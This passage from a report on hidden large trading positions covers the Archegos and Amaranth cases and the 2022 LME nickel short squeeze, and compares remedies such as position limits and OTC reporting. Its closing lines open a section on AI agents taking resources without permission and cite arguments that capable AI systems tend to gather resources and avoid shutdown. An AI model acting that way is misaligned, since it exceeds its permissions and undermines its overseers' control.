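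Shareholders also sued Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, alleging that the banks sold shares because they secretly knew Archegos was about to fail. A federal appeals court rejected the claims in September 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Morgan Stanley, Goldman Prevail in Archegos-Tied Claims Appeal* (2025) reported that the court found Archegos was not an insider of the companies whose shares it had bet on, and that the banks, as brokers dealing with it at arm's length, owed it no special duty of loyalty. The law firm O'Melveny (2025) explains that the insider-trading claims could not succeed without such duties.

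The ruling shows why banks might not voluntarily share information about a client, though it did not address whether they should. A bank that discovers the danger first can avoid losses by selling before the others, and telling them would remove that advantage.

In December 2021 the SEC proposed requiring traders to publicly disclose very large swap positions in a single company. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The SEC can now see individual swaps in the repositories, but a bank still can't see the total of a client's swaps with the bank's competitors in any public record.

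### Data that nobody had added up

Complete records of both positions existed while the positions were growing. NYMEX and ICE each had records of Amaranth's trades under Amaranth's name, and each bank had records of its own swaps with Archegos. To get a total, someone had to add up the records, which required the right to collect them all, a way to recognise the same client in each, and a common unit for different contracts.

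The CFTC was poorly equipped for this in 2007. It had no standard format for the position data it received from brokers and clearing members, so a team of 12 had to compile the data every day. Its computers could not detect violations that involved more than one exchange. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that a system that could would cost $3.5 million to $4.5 million, but the agency's next budget request included no money to start on it.

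Collecting swap reports did not solve the problem immediately, because firms reported their swaps in so many different formats that the CFTC struggled to use the data. In 2013 Scott O'Malia, a CFTC commissioner, said that staff could not find the "London Whale" in the data. This was the nickname of a JPMorgan trader whose credit swaps had cost the bank more than $6 billion in 2012.

NYMEX might not have acted sooner even with a complete total. By the end of May 2006 it already knew Amaranth's share of NYMEX contracts, which the Senate staff thought was enough to justify ordering a cut. On June 1 a NYMEX official recommended raising the fund's review level for long positions from 23,000 contracts to 40,000.

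## The nickel short position spread over several banks, 2022–26

On March 8, 2022, nickel on the London Metal Exchange (LME) reached $101,365 a tonne, more than three times its price at the start of the previous day. A short squeeze, not a corner, caused the rise. The large hidden position was short, and its holder was squeezed. Press reports linked the position mainly to Tsingshan, a Chinese producer of nickel and stainless steel that had sold nickel forward, reportedly to hedge its production.

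The consultancy Oliver Wyman also called the episode a short squeeze, in a review that the LME (2023) commissioned and published. The consultants had trading data from the exchange and its members, but they named no traders, so readers cannot be certain that any of the figures describe Tsingshan. They did not investigate whether anyone had broken the rules.

Nickel prices on the afternoon of March 7, 2022 did not show the usual sign of a corner. A corner makes metal for immediate delivery unusually expensive, but nickel for delivery in three months cost more than nickel for delivery in two days. Most of the buyers were traders with short positions or those traders' banks. Between March 4 and March 8, financial clients such as funds did 18 per cent of the outright buying, and about 60 per cent of their buying went into new or larger long positions. Their new bets on a rise therefore made up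 only about 11 per cent of all outright buying.

Somebody may have been putting pressure on the shorts earlier in the year. The premium for immediate delivery reached a record in mid-February, and in late February three holders owned 89 per cent of the nickel warrants in LME warehouses. These possible signs of a corner made traders nervous, but they do not explain why the three-month price jumped in March.

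### Nickel the exchange would not accept

A producer that has sold futures can normally deliver its own metal if the price rises, but many nickel producers cannot. An LME nickel contract is for six tonnes of metal at least 99.8 per cent pure, in one of a few shapes and from an approved brand. This "Class 1" nickel made up about a quarter of world supply in 2021. Half was nickel pig iron, an alloy with 3 to 14 per cent nickel that Chinese companies developed as a cheaper ingredient for stainless steel. Tsingshan's output did not meet the contract's terms, according to Fastmarkets' *Accountability still in question over LME nickel saga*.

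Nickel pig iron has no futures market, so some producers hedge with LME nickel futures. Suppose a producer sells futures at $20,000 a tonne and the LME price rises to $50,000. It loses $30,000 a tonne on the futures. If the nickel in its pig iron gains as much value, it breaks even, but if that nickel gains only $5,000 a tonne, the producer is $25,000 a tonne worse off. The two prices had usually moved together, but by March 3 the LME price was $6,700 a tonne higher than the price of nickel in pig iron, because traders feared that sanctions would cut off Class 1 nickel from Russia.

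Even a producer with a perfect hedge can run out of cash when prices rise. It has to pay margin on its futures immediately, but receives the higher price for its metal only when it sells the metal, perhaps months later.

A producer that sells a year's output because it expects prices to fall is both hedging and speculating, so nobody can tell from Tsingshan's position alone whether it was really a hedge. Oliver Wyman found that producers' short positions were usually smaller than a year's output, which it considered normal, and that some large consumers had hedged more than five years ahead. It also mentioned reports that some producers had sold forward because they thought the price was too high. Fastmarkets saw no indication that anyone had broken the rules, but it asked how large a position the banks would have let Tsingshan build, since the company's production could not be delivered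 on the LME and was out of proportion to the size of the nickel market.

### One client, as many as twelve banks

Much of the short position was in over-the-counter (OTC) contracts with LME members, the banks and brokers that can trade on the exchange directly. Suppose a producer sells 10,000 lots of nickel privately to five banks, 2,000 lots to each. Each bank would lose money if the price fell, so it protects itself by selling 2,000 lots of futures on the LME. The exchange sees five banks that are each short 2,000 lots, and its own records don't show that all five positions result from one client's trades.

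Now the price rises by $25,000 a tonne. Each bank owes the clearing house $300 million on its futures, and the producer owes each bank the same amount. As long as the producer pays, the banks lose nothing. If it stops paying, each bank has to cover the $300 million itself and is left with short futures that are no longer offset by a solvent client's position. The obvious way to limit the loss is to buy the futures back. If all five banks do this, they try to buy 10,000 lots, almost as much as the whole exchange traded on an average day in the months before the squeeze.

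The real positions were larger and harder to trace. Before the squeeze, four LME users were each short between 13,000 and 24,000 lots, or 78,000 to 144,000 tonnes. Of the ten largest short positions, only two were entirely on the exchange. Three were entirely over the counter (OTC), and the other five were about half OTC on average. The ten holders used an average of five LME members each, and one used twelve.

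A large producer may use several banks because none of them wants to take the whole risk, so this arrangement need not have been an attempt to hide the position. But the effect was the same as with Archegos and its banks. One member told Oliver Wyman that it found it harder to decide how much risk to accept without knowing a client's full position.

### What the LME could see

LME managers looked at some large positions before March 2022. They told Oliver Wyman that when they saw a large position on the exchange, they assumed it was the owner's whole position, although the owner had an even larger one over the counter. NYMEX had made a similar mistake with Amaranth's gas position in 2006.

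The exchange also had information that it did not use. Its accountability level for nickel, above which it could ask for an explanation, was 6,000 lots. On March 4, five holders had net short positions above that level on the exchange alone. LME staff routinely asked about overly large positions for a single delivery date, because they worried that someone might corner that date, but they did not routinely ask about overly large totals across all dates. According to Oliver Wyman, asking systematically about the totals could have uncovered the OTC positions, because many of the banks' futures were hedges for private contracts with clients. The exchange had never told a trader to reduce a position as a result of the questions its staff did ask.

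British rules also set legal limits on positions, which covered OTC contracts as well as futures. For most delivery dates the limit was 80,200 lots, or more than 480,000 tonnes, about six times the nickel available in LME warehouses in late February. None of the largest positions exceeded the limit.

### From a press report to $100,000

The shorts built their positions many months before the squeeze. LME stocks were falling at the same time, from 173,000 tonnes in mid-September 2021 to 80,000 tonnes, or about ten days of world demand, on February 24, 2022.

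On February 14 Bloomberg reported that Tsingshan and several other Chinese companies had large short positions in nickel, and that an unidentified buyer held 50 to 80 per cent of the LME's stock. It mentioned the risk of a short squeeze. Most of the traders who spoke to Oliver Wyman had found the reports credible. Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, and metal prices rose. In early March, offers to sell nickel fell to around 30 per cent of their usual volume, because few traders wanted to be short when others might soon have to buy.

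Smaller producers and merchants started to buy back their short positions on Friday, March 4. Nickel rose 7.4 per cent that day, while aluminium and zinc barely moved. On Monday, higher prices led to larger margin calls, traders bought to reduce their risk, and their purchases raised the price again. Some of the traders with the largest short positions began to miss payments to their banks, and the banks bought futures on the exchange to protect themselves. The *Final Notice* (2025) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British exchanges, describes the next 31 hours in detail.

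| London time | Price per tonne | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 7, 1:00 a.m. | $29,770 | Trading opened |
| March 7, 7:16 a.m. | About $37,000 | The price was up almost 28 per cent since Friday |
| March 7, 7:00 p.m. | $50,300 | Trading closed |
| March 8, 4:49 a.m. | $60,000 | Staff switched off the automatic price controls |
| March 8, 6:08 a.m. | $101,365 | The price peaked |
| March 8, 6:33 a.m. | $80,010 | The price had fallen after two large buyers stopped |
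| March 8, 8:15 a.m. | About $80,000 | The LME suspended trading |

Between Friday and Monday, LME members paid almost $16 billion in margin to the exchange's clearing house, LME Clear. On Monday afternoon, LME Clear stopped making extra margin calls during the day after a manager warned that they were adding to the stress. By Tuesday, clients owed their banks nearly $6 billion in unpaid OTC margin, and two clients had missed more than $2 billion in margin calls on Monday and Tuesday.

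At the time, LME executives did not think the market was disorderly. On Monday they attributed nickel's rise mainly to fear of sanctions on Russia, according to the High Court's *Elliott Associates L.P. v The London Metal Exchange* (2023). That evening a board member asked why aluminium had fallen by 3 per cent when Russia was a large producer of both metals. One manager replied, apparently correctly, that sanctions explained the first 10 or 15 per cent of nickel's rise and that short sellers buying to close their positions explained the rest.

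The exchange's special committee had met at 4 p.m. and considered limiting how far the price could rise. It decided against this because it feared unintended consequences and thought the price was more likely to fall. Instead, it capped the premium for immediate delivery (backwardation), a measure against a shortage of deliverable metal. An LME member wrote that evening that "nickel does not have a backwardation problem". The cap did not help because the three-month price was the one rising.

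The missing OTC data would have been most useful in that meeting. When trading closed on Monday, the five largest shorts still held 57,000 lots, only 7 per cent fewer than on Friday morning. Every further $10,000 rise in the price would cost them about $3.4 billion. A committee that knew this would have been much less likely to expect the price to fall, because the holders who most needed to buy had hardly started buying.

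A small LME team in Hong Kong watched the market overnight. The exchange's price bands rejected orders too far from recent prices, and traders complained that their orders were not getting through. The team had learned to treat the bands as protection against typing errors and faulty trading programs, and it had no instruction to call the executives in London if the price kept rising. At 4:49 a.m. it switched the bands off. One band had stopped the price from moving more than $6,000 an hour, and without it the price rose by more than $41,000 in 79 minutes.

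It took little buying to double the price. The shorts closed only about 1,400 lots (8,400 tonnes) overall that morning. When the two main buyers stopped ordering above $100,000, the price fell by about a fifth within minutes.

### The cancelled trades

Matthew Chamberlain, the LME's chief executive, woke at about 5:30 a.m. and saw the price. He found no news that explained it, and by 5:50 he had concluded the market was disorderly. An hour and a half later, LME Clear calculated that members would owe another $19.75 billion by 9 a.m. It expected at least five of them to default, and Chamberlain thought at least four others were at risk.

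After suspending trading, the executives had to decide what to do about the trades members had already made that morning. The Court of Appeal's *R (Elliott Associates) v London Metal Exchange* (2024) lists the options they discussed. They could let the trades stand and use their prices to calculate margin, let them stand but calculate margin from Monday's closing price, change the trades' prices, or cancel them. The executives feared that the first option would cause several defaults at once. LME Clear would then take over the defaulting members' short positions and have to buy nickel to close them, pushing the price up further. Shortly after noon the exchange announced that it was cancelling every nickel trade made since midnight, worth about $12 billion.

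The cancellation helped members who faced margin calls and hurt those who had sold at high prices. The investment firm Elliott had bought options in 2021 that let it buy nickel at $23,000 to $27,000 a tonne, and it sold at a large profit on the morning of March 8. Elliott and the trading firm Jane Street both sued. Elliott said the cancellation had cost it $456 million, and Jane Street said it had lost $15 million.

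Elliott argued that the LME had no power to cancel the trades, had given Elliott no chance to object, and had not tried to find out why the price rose. It also pointed out that Chamberlain did not know his staff had switched off the price bands. The High Court ruled for the exchange in November 2023, and Elliott lost its appeal in October 2024. The appeal judges held that Elliott's unfinished trades were property under human rights law, which the High Court had denied. But they found the cancellation fair, rational, proportionate and lawful, according to a summary by Brick Court Chambers, whose barristers represented the LME.

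The FCA later confirmed that Elliott was right about the price bands. But the courts were deciding whether the LME had acted lawfully in an emergency, not whether it had run its market well. The executives' fear of defaults was reasonable given what they knew that morning. Cancelling the trades may still hurt the exchange in the next squeeze, when it will need traders willing to sell at high prices, and they will remember that it cancelled such sales in 2022.

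Nickel trading resumed on March 16, with daily price moves limited to 15 per cent. The LME did not reopen nickel trading during Asian hours until March 2023.

### Who knew, and when

| | Banks | LME | UK regulators | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulation began | Many months before March 2022 | Same | Same | Same |
| First credible warning | February 14, 2022 at the latest | February 14 at the latest | February 14 from the press; March 7 from the LME | February 14 |
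| Knew the size and the owner | Each knew its own part from the first trade; no sign that any knew the total before March 8 | After March 8 for the whole position | Apparently after March 8, though they may have had the data earlier | Tsingshan's name on February 14; no official figure for its position |
| Effective action | None before March 8 | March 8, when it suspended trading | None before March 8 | None possible |

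The detection lag was at least several months, but outsiders cannot calculate it exactly because the position's start date is not public. The LME acted before it knew the size of the position, as Sumitomo had when it removed Hamanaka. When the LME acted, a warning that named the main short and predicted a squeeze had been public for 22 days.

Chamberlain blamed the lack of information about off-exchange positions. South China Morning Post's *HKEX-owned London Metal Exchange should tighten rules* also quoted a critic who said the review confirmed that the exchange had lacked the systems and controls to manage the crisis. The two explanations are compatible, because the LME could not see the off-exchange positions but could see five large net shorts on its own market and a price that had risen 69 per cent in a day.

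Fastmarkets, a price-reporting company with its own news service, argued instead that British financial regulators could already see all the positions, including the OTC ones that banks were building up for Tsingshan and others, because they supervise both the banks and the exchange. It put Tsingshan's OTC short at more than $4 billion and asked why no bank had told the LME about it. For years the exchange had asked its members for more information about OTC trading, but most had refused, saying that reporting would be complicated and expensive and that private trades were none of the exchange's business.

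The second part of the complaint is stronger. Members had opposed the reports that would have shown the LME what was happening, and some of the same firms may later have had to buy nickel in a panic. A bank also had little reason to volunteer its client's position, since competitors might have learned about it and traded against the client. Fastmarkets offered no evidence that regulators had added the banks' positions together by client.

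### Limits, reports and a fine

Oliver Wyman made 27 recommendations under seven objectives, and several would have applied directly to the 2022 position. It recommended that the LME set its own limits on a trader's position, both for each delivery date and across all dates, and require members to report large OTC positions and large missed margin payments. Anyone asking for a hedge exemption would have to show that they could afford the position and that the hedge matched the physical metal, including whether they could deliver it. A producer of nickel pig iron would have struggled to show this, because the LME does not accept nickel pig iron for delivery.

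By the time the review appeared in January 2023, the exchange had introduced daily price limits and regular OTC reports. A price limit gives shorts time to raise cash or find someone to take over their contracts privately, but it doesn't reduce the amount of metal they owe. Some traders told Oliver Wyman that limits would have prevented the crisis, while others thought the price would have risen just as far, but more slowly. Most preferred a slower rise in either case.

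The OTC reports cover the position itself, and members now submit them every week. Weekly reports are frequent enough to spot a short position that takes months to build, but too infrequent to follow a squeeze that lasts from Friday to Tuesday. A prompt report of a missed payment would be more useful for that.

In March 2025 the FCA fined the LME £9.2 million, reduced from £13.2 million because the exchange agreed to settle early. It was the FCA's first fine against a British exchange. The FCA punished the LME for poorly trained staff, weak arrangements for alerting executives and the misuse of its price bands. It accepted that the LME could not see the short positions and did not fine it for failing to find them. In its response, reprinted in Markets Media's *First FCA Enforcement and Fine Against a Recognised Investment Exchange*, the LME said that large OTC positions had spilled over into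 its market, and accepted that the price had then risen faster than it would have if certain LME systems had worked properly.

Britain has since given exchanges more responsibility for position limits. Under rules that came fully into force on July 6, 2026, the LME sets and enforces the limits, which the FCA used to do. The limits apply to futures and economically equivalent OTC contracts (Mayer Brown, 2025). In a summary of its plans, the LME said it would calculate net positions for each company and group of companies. Members have to report their own positions and their clients', down to the final client. New accountability thresholds replace the old levels, and one of them applies to a trader's total position across all dates.

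These rules address most of what went wrong in 2022. Reports that name the final client would show that one producer was behind the futures held by several banks, and the threshold for total positions covers the kind of excess that LME staff used to ignore. Staff will still have to decide what to do about a large position with a genuine commercial reason, and the exchange earns its income from the firms it may have to restrict.

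The FCA also dropped a proposal that would have strengthened the system by making exchanges collect additional information, including OTC positions, in specified circumstances. According to A&O Shearman's *UK Financial Conduct Authority Policy Statement*, exchanges need only have the power to obtain OTC data, and they must satisfy the FCA that they are using their powers appropriately. The LME said in its consultation paper, *Introducing Regulatory Position Limits, Exemptions and Position Management Controls* (2026), that it intended to continue monitoring positions both on and off the exchange, but another exchange could choose to collect less.

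### Has the new data led to earlier action?

There seems to be no public example yet of OTC reports leading the LME to reduce a dangerous position before it disrupted the market. Such a success could easily stay secret, because if a member reported a client's large short and the exchange quietly persuaded the client to cut it, neither the exchange nor the client would have much reason to announce it. The lack of an example is therefore weak evidence that the reports are failing, but it also means that nobody outside the exchange can check whether they work.

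The clearest recent intervention was in aluminium. In November 2026, with stocks low and a few firms holding much of the metal, buyers were paying the highest premium in almost forty years for quick delivery. On November 24 the LME temporarily tightened its lending rules, which date from the reforms after the copper scandal. Traders holding more than 30 per cent of the available stock, rather than 50 per cent, now had to lend metal at a capped price, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報's *LME收緊大額倉位規定 以緩解鋁市場挾倉壓力* (2026). *LME разрешит хранение первичного алюминия на складах вне своей системы в Гонконге* (2026), in the Russian trade publication Металлургический бюллетень, reported that the exchange said it wanted to reduce the risk of large positions having undue influence.

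This response to large positions came late, when the premium was already extreme. It also relied on a rule about warehouse stocks and contracts close to delivery, both of which the exchange could see long before it collected OTC reports. Neither account mentions OTC data. The concern in aluminium was also large holders of metal, rather than large shorts who could not pay, as in nickel.

The new rules do not appear to have driven traders away, although critics of closer oversight often predict this. *LME looks to the future after record year* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports four consecutive record quarters of trading on the LME, and Fastmarkets thought that greater transparency about OTC positions had helped volumes recover. Other causes, such as volatile metal prices, could also explain the growth. But the growth weakens the argument members made before 2022 that OTC reporting would cost too much.

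## The market cases compared

The table below compares eight of the cases. On the evidence, copper and the 1989 soybeans were corners, and silver may have been one. The other five positions either were not corners or were never proven to be, but each was big enough to worry officials or damage a market.

| Case | What hid the position | Who knew first | Accumulation began | First warning | Size and owner known | Effective action, or what ended it | What followed |
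|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet grain, 1972: 19 million tonnes | Separate secret deals with several sellers | Each seller, for its own sales | July 1972 | Unclear | After most of the buying | Late August 1972: US changed its export subsidy, too late | Exporters must report sales (1973) |
| Hunt soybeans, 1977: 23 million bushels | Relatives' accounts | CFTC and the broker | Mid-1976 | Early 1977, position reports | By late April 1977 | None: contracts expired | Court ruled that the family had acted together (1979) |
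| Silver, 1979–80: 195 million ounces | About 20 brokers, a Bermuda company, bullion | The Hunts' staff; each broker, for its own part | July 1979 (older holding from 1973) | Probably July 27, 1979, CFTC | November 6, 1979 for the Hunts' own futures; after March 26, 1980 for everything | January 21, 1980: Comex allowed only closing trades; loans ran out in March | Position limits on all US futures |
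| Copper, 1985–96: nearly 2 million tonnes | Notebooks, forged papers, false supply contracts | The trader; later Merrill's staff | 1985 (main account from 1994) | 1991, another metals trader | Between November 1995 and June 1996 | May 8, 1996: Sumitomo moved the trader | London lending rules (1998) |
| Ferruzzi soybeans, 1989: over 20 million bushels | Hedging claim hid the purpose | CFTC and the exchange | Late 1988 | By May 16, 1989, position reports | By May 16, 1989 | July 11, 1989: exchange ordered a cut | Record exchange fine |
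| Amaranth gas, 2006 | Two exchanges, one without position reports | NYMEX, for its own part | 2005 at the latest | 2005, NYMEX reviews | After the collapse | None: margin money ran out in September 2006 | Position reports for the main gas swap (2009) |
| Archegos shares, 2020–21: $160 billion | Swaps with several banks, false statements | Each bank, for its own part | About March 2020 | March 2021, missed margin calls | March 25, 2021, by the banks | Late March 2021: banks sold | SEC proposed public disclosure, then withdrew it |
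| Nickel short, 2022 | Private contracts with as many as 12 banks and brokers | Each bank, for its own part | Many months before March 2022 | February 14, 2022, press | After March 8, 2022 | March 8, 2022: LME suspended trading | Weekly reports of private contracts |

### Warnings, delays and missing facts

The first warning came from official data in the Hunt soybean, Ferruzzi and Amaranth cases, and probably in the silver case. All four involved futures on American exchanges, where the CFTC or the exchange already tracked large positions by the holder's name. In London, the warnings came from outsiders: another metals trader in the copper case and the press in the nickel case.

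Brokers and banks often knew about part of a position long before anyone else because they had opened the accounts. As far as the public record shows, none of them was the first to alert the authorities. They had commercial reasons to keep quiet, as Merrill did in the copper case.

Detection took longer than response in silver, copper, nickel, Archegos and the 1989 soybean case. The exception was the Hunts' soybean position, which the CFTC pieced together within months but could not reduce before the contracts expired. But the detection lag starts with the first trade, when the position is small and nobody has much reason to look for it, so it is fair to blame officials only for the time they lost after a warning. They lost about 25 weeks in silver and five years in copper, but only 22 days in nickel.

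The Soviet buyers, Amaranth, Archegos and the nickel producer each dealt through several companies or markets, and nobody added up the parts in time to see the total size. In two other cases, it was hard to tell who owned the positions. The Hunts used relatives and a Bermuda company, and in the 1978 coffee case the CFTC never obtained the names of a Swiss broker's clients. In the copper and 1989 soybean cases, officials knew early that one company's position was very large, but they could not be sure of its purpose.

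Knowing the size and owner of a position was therefore not enough. In the two soybean cases, the CFTC knew both while the positions were still open, but it was slow to get one position reduced and never got the other reduced.

Most of the new rules closed the gap that the last trader had used, but the next large position was often in a market they did not cover. Limits on American futures did not apply to copper in London, and reports on gas swaps did not include swaps on company shares. The traders were not necessarily evading the rules. Nickel producers, for example, hedged in London because the LME was the main market for nickel futures.

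### The cases missing from the table

These cases became public because something went wrong. Quiet successes stay out of the news, and so do corners that nobody notices.

The best-known historical sample has a similar bias. Allen, Litov and Mei (2004), in *Large Investors, Price Manipulation, and Limits to Arbitrage*, started from a published chronology of Wall Street and kept only the corners that other histories confirmed. They also needed daily trading data, which ruled out corners before 1863. That left 13 cases between 1863 and 1928, plus the Hunts' silver corner in 1980. All 14 involved company shares except the silver corner and the 1869 gold corner.

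Ten of the 14 attempts succeeded, meaning that the manipulator controlled almost all the available shares and could dictate the price. This sample probably overstates the success rate, because historians have little reason to record failed attempts. Failed corners are also harder to detect from prices. On the day of the corner, the gap between the highest and lowest price averaged 36.1 per cent of the closing price for successful corners and 5.5 per cent for failed ones.

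The sample is also a poor guide to commodities, because a high price can draw in more copper or wheat from elsewhere, but the supply of shares grows only if the company issues more. In April 1864 Cornelius Vanderbilt and his allies held 137,000 shares of the Harlem railroad, although only 110,000 existed. Short sellers had sold them the other 27,000 without owning them.

A list of famous cases appears to leave out many commodity corners. Pirrong documented 124 corners and squeezes in the United States between 1867 and 1921, more than two a year, while Allen and colleagues include one commodity case from those years.

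Successful corners may be especially easy to overlook today. At least four of the eight holders in the table lost more than a billion dollars, and their losses helped make them famous. Pirrong says somebody successfully cornered silver in 1998, when London could not test the purity of extra metal fast enough to make it deliverable. That episode is much less well known than the Hunts' failure. As of 2017, Britain had not brought a successful case over a corner or squeeze, despite signs of one in cocoa in 2010. The table is therefore weak evidence of how often hidden accumulation is profitable.

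Successful interventions are missing too. The CFTC says in its account of its market surveillance programme that its staff and the exchanges contact traders when a problem develops, and that most issues end without emergency action. It had by then used its emergency powers only four times, which it presents as a sign that it intervenes only as a last resort. But the number would be just as low if officials had missed corners or been too reluctant to act.

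The CFTC's records were too incomplete to settle the question. In a 2007 report on energy trading, GAO found that CFTC staff routinely questioned traders who held large positions close to expiry. If a trader gave a reasonable explanation, staff took no further action and made no formal record. A large oil refiner told GAO that NYMEX staff called nearly every month to check that a big trade matched real barrels of oil. Such checks may have prevented a lot of trouble, but it is impossible to tell how much without a record of each case.

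The table cannot show whether quiet warnings work, because it includes only cases that became public. Suppose that 100 dangerous positions arise. If phone calls resolve 90 of them, the other ten become public, and if calls resolve only ten, the other 90 do. Either way, the call failed in every public case.

### Prevention or punishment?

Economists and lawyers disagree about whether to prevent large positions or punish people who abuse them. Jeffrey Williams, an expert witness at the Hunt trial, favours prevention. In *Manipulation on Trial* (1995), he concluded that the courts had oversimplified the economics and in effect made the law after the event. He blamed the exchanges for not having rules ready to restrain large-scale trading when prices moved unusually. The legal scholar Jerry Markham called manipulation "the unprosecutable crime" and also wanted to prevent it. According to CAIA,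 an association of investment professionals, Berkovitz has cited the Hunts, Ferruzzi and Amaranth to argue for position limits.

Frank Easterbrook, a legal scholar and judge, thought exchanges would do much of the policing of corners voluntarily. Traders do not want to be cornered, so an exchange that tolerates corners should lose business to one that doesn't. Daniel Fischel and David Ross also favoured self-regulation, and they doubted that courts could reliably identify manipulation.

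Pirrong disagrees with both camps. He thinks governments need to deter corners, but by imposing large penalties afterwards. Unlike Fischel and Ross, he trusts courts to recognise a corner if they use good statistics.

Pirrong objects to self-regulation because customers may stay with an exchange even if they occasionally get cornered. A hedger who gains a lot from trading will put up with some manipulation, and a new exchange with few traders is expensive to use, however good its rules. Stopping a corner also shifts money between an exchange's own members, so they may block any rule against it. *The Self-Regulation of Commodity Exchanges* (Pirrong 1995) examined ten exchanges as they operated before there were laws against manipulation and found that they did little or nothing to curb it. The Chicago Board of Trade condemned corners in 1868 but repeatedly turned down rules against them over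 the following decades.

Allen and colleagues provide a possible counterexample. In 1920 the New York Stock Exchange adopted rules to discourage corners, and their sample has only one planned corner after that, in the shares of the grocery chain Piggly Wiggly in 1923. But the sample also has no corners between 1872 and 1901, or between 1901 and 1920. Corners in famous shares were already so rare that having few after 1920 is weak evidence that the rules worked.

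#### The case for penalties

*Squeezes, Corpses, and the Anti-Manipulation Provisions of the Commodity Exchange Act* (Pirrong, 1994) argues that penalties work best when the offence is easy to detect afterwards, the offender is rich enough to pay, he knows he is committing an offence, and trials are cheap. Pirrong thinks corners meet all four conditions. They leave a clear pattern in prices and shipments, only wealthy traders can attempt them, and nobody corners a market by accident. Trials would be rare because the threat of a penalty would deter most people.

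The penalty also has to account for the chance of escape. If a corner causes $100 million of harm and courts catch half of all cornerers, a $100 million fine costs a cornerer only $50 million on average, so the fine would have to be $200 million to match the harm. By this standard Sumitomo's penalty, which roughly matched its gains, was too low. Gains can also be far smaller than the harm to others. According to the CFTC, the trading firm Optiver made about $1 million to $2 million by moving oil and gasoline prices, but Pirrong notes that the same price changes affected contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

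The cases partly support his four conditions. Ferruzzi's corner was easy to see afterwards, but the company was nearly bankrupt within four years, and Minpeco's seven-year suit against the Hunts was expensive. Even the strictest law against corners would have applied to at most three of the eight positions in the table, and Amaranth and the nickel short did great damage though neither was a corner.

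Courts have hardly tried the approach, though. As of 2017 the CFTC had won only one manipulation case in court, and it did not involve a corner. Pirrong blames the agency's own rulings. In the *Indiana Farm Bureau* case, corn futures rose 30 per cent on the last day of trading in July 1973, and immediately afterwards cash corn sold for 30 per cent less than the closing futures price. The commissioners still did not accept this as evidence of an artificial price. They also asked what the trader had intended when buying the contracts, although a cornerer uses market power when selling them. Pirrong says this gives every honest buyer a "manipulation option", the chance to exploit trapped shorts later without being punished.

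The law's vague wording has also caused problems. The CFTC accused BP of cornering the propane market in February 2004, and a former BP trader pleaded guilty to conspiring to do so. In another criminal case over the same events, prosecutors alleged fraud instead of cornering. A judge dismissed those charges in 2009, partly because using market power is not in itself fraud. Markham, Williams and Pirrong all want a more precise definition of what the law forbids, though they disagree about most other remedies.

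#### The case for limits

Pirrong objects that position limits restrict honest speculators, who take on risks that hedgers want to avoid and whose trading brings information into prices. Limits also tend to stay the same for years while deliverable supply keeps changing, so a limit can be too strict one year and too loose the next. The lawyer Robert Zwirb, another critic of federal limits, points out that the CFTC itself has said exchanges can update limits faster than it can (Zwirb, in *Limits on Energy Derivatives*).

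The three cases that Berkovitz cites support position limits less clearly than he suggests. The silver market had no limits until late in the buildup, so that case shows the risk of having none. Ferruzzi was allowed to exceed the soybean limit because it claimed to be hedging, and Amaranth moved to another exchange when NYMEX told it to cut its position. To work, limits would have to cover every market where a trader can hold an equivalent position, and officials would have to check that hedges are real.

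Pirrong, though a critic, concedes that preventive measures helped avert a "manipulation explosion" after the courts and the CFTC made convictions very difficult. This is his judgment rather than a measurement. Corners were also becoming rarer before federal regulation. In its 1923 ruling upholding the Grain Futures Act, the Supreme Court described them as "ever recurring" before 1900 but infrequent since.

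His argument about cost also looks weaker for surveillance than for limits. The CFTC budgeted $5.2 million for market surveillance in 1994, and Ferruzzi's class-action settlement alone was about four times that amount. The exchanges probably spent more on surveillance than the CFTC, but preventing even one such corner every few years could still justify much of the expense.

The silver case also doesn't support his claim that a cornerer has little to lose from emergency action. He reasons that if officials force a cornerer to sell, he still gets a normal market price. But the Hunts' own buying had helped push up the price of silver, so when they could no longer buy, their remaining silver lost much of its value.

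### How strong is the evidence for each remedy?

The grades below rate the evidence that each remedy worked, not its appeal in theory. A "strong" remedy worked in several cases with no obvious alternative explanation. A "moderate" remedy clearly helped at least once, but the evidence is thin or the remedy had a serious drawback.

| Remedy | Evidence that it worked | Evidence against | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
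| Reports of large positions, added up by owner | Revealed the Hunts' and Ferruzzi's soybeans | Missed positions in other markets; did not reduce any position | Strong for detection only |
| Extra supply, or forced lending | A Bank of England offer removed most of the overpricing in a government bond in 1998 | Only one clear success | Moderate |
| Orders to cut a position or stop adding to it | Broke up Ferruzzi's July position; stopped the Hunts' buildup in silver futures | Amaranth moved to ICE | Moderate |
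| Refusing credit | Ended the Hunts' silver buying | Came late and endangered their brokers | Moderate |
| Position limits set in advance | The CFTC beat the Hunts in court without proving intent | Exemptions for hedgers; positions can move elsewhere | Weak to moderate |
| Penalties afterwards | Hunts and Sumitomo paid large sums | Years late; no sign that they deterred the next trader | Weak |
| Higher margins | No clear success | The Hunts paid from their gains, while shorts left the market | Weak |
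| Self-regulation without government pressure | Possibly the stock exchange's 1920 rules | Ten early exchanges did little | Weak |
| Quiet warnings | Officials say they often work | Ferruzzi refused at least 16 requests | Unknown |

The evidence on extra supply comes mostly from a single bond, but it is unusually clear because the overpricing shrank so soon after the offer. Like the London lending rules, such an offer works without proof of intent, but it requires someone who has the goods to lend. A central bank can readily lend a government's bonds, while no comparable institution could have supplied refined nickel in March 2022.

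Penalties get a low grade partly because deterrence is hard to observe. A trader who decides not to attempt a corner leaves little trace, as does one who changes his mind after a phone call from regulators. Simple records would help researchers learn more about the calls. In 2007 GAO recommended that the CFTC explore keeping written records of its inquiries and their results. If staff noted the size of each position before and after they called, researchers could compare traders who received a call with similar traders who did not.

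## AI agents that took resources without permission, 2025–26

Traders build hidden positions to make money. Some researchers have argued that an AI agent could gather resources even when its task has nothing to do with money. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that more computing power, money or energy helps with almost any goal, so a capable enough system will tend to acquire them unless its designers take care to prevent it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he expected systems with very different final goals to share several intermediate ones, including gathering resources and avoiding shutdown.

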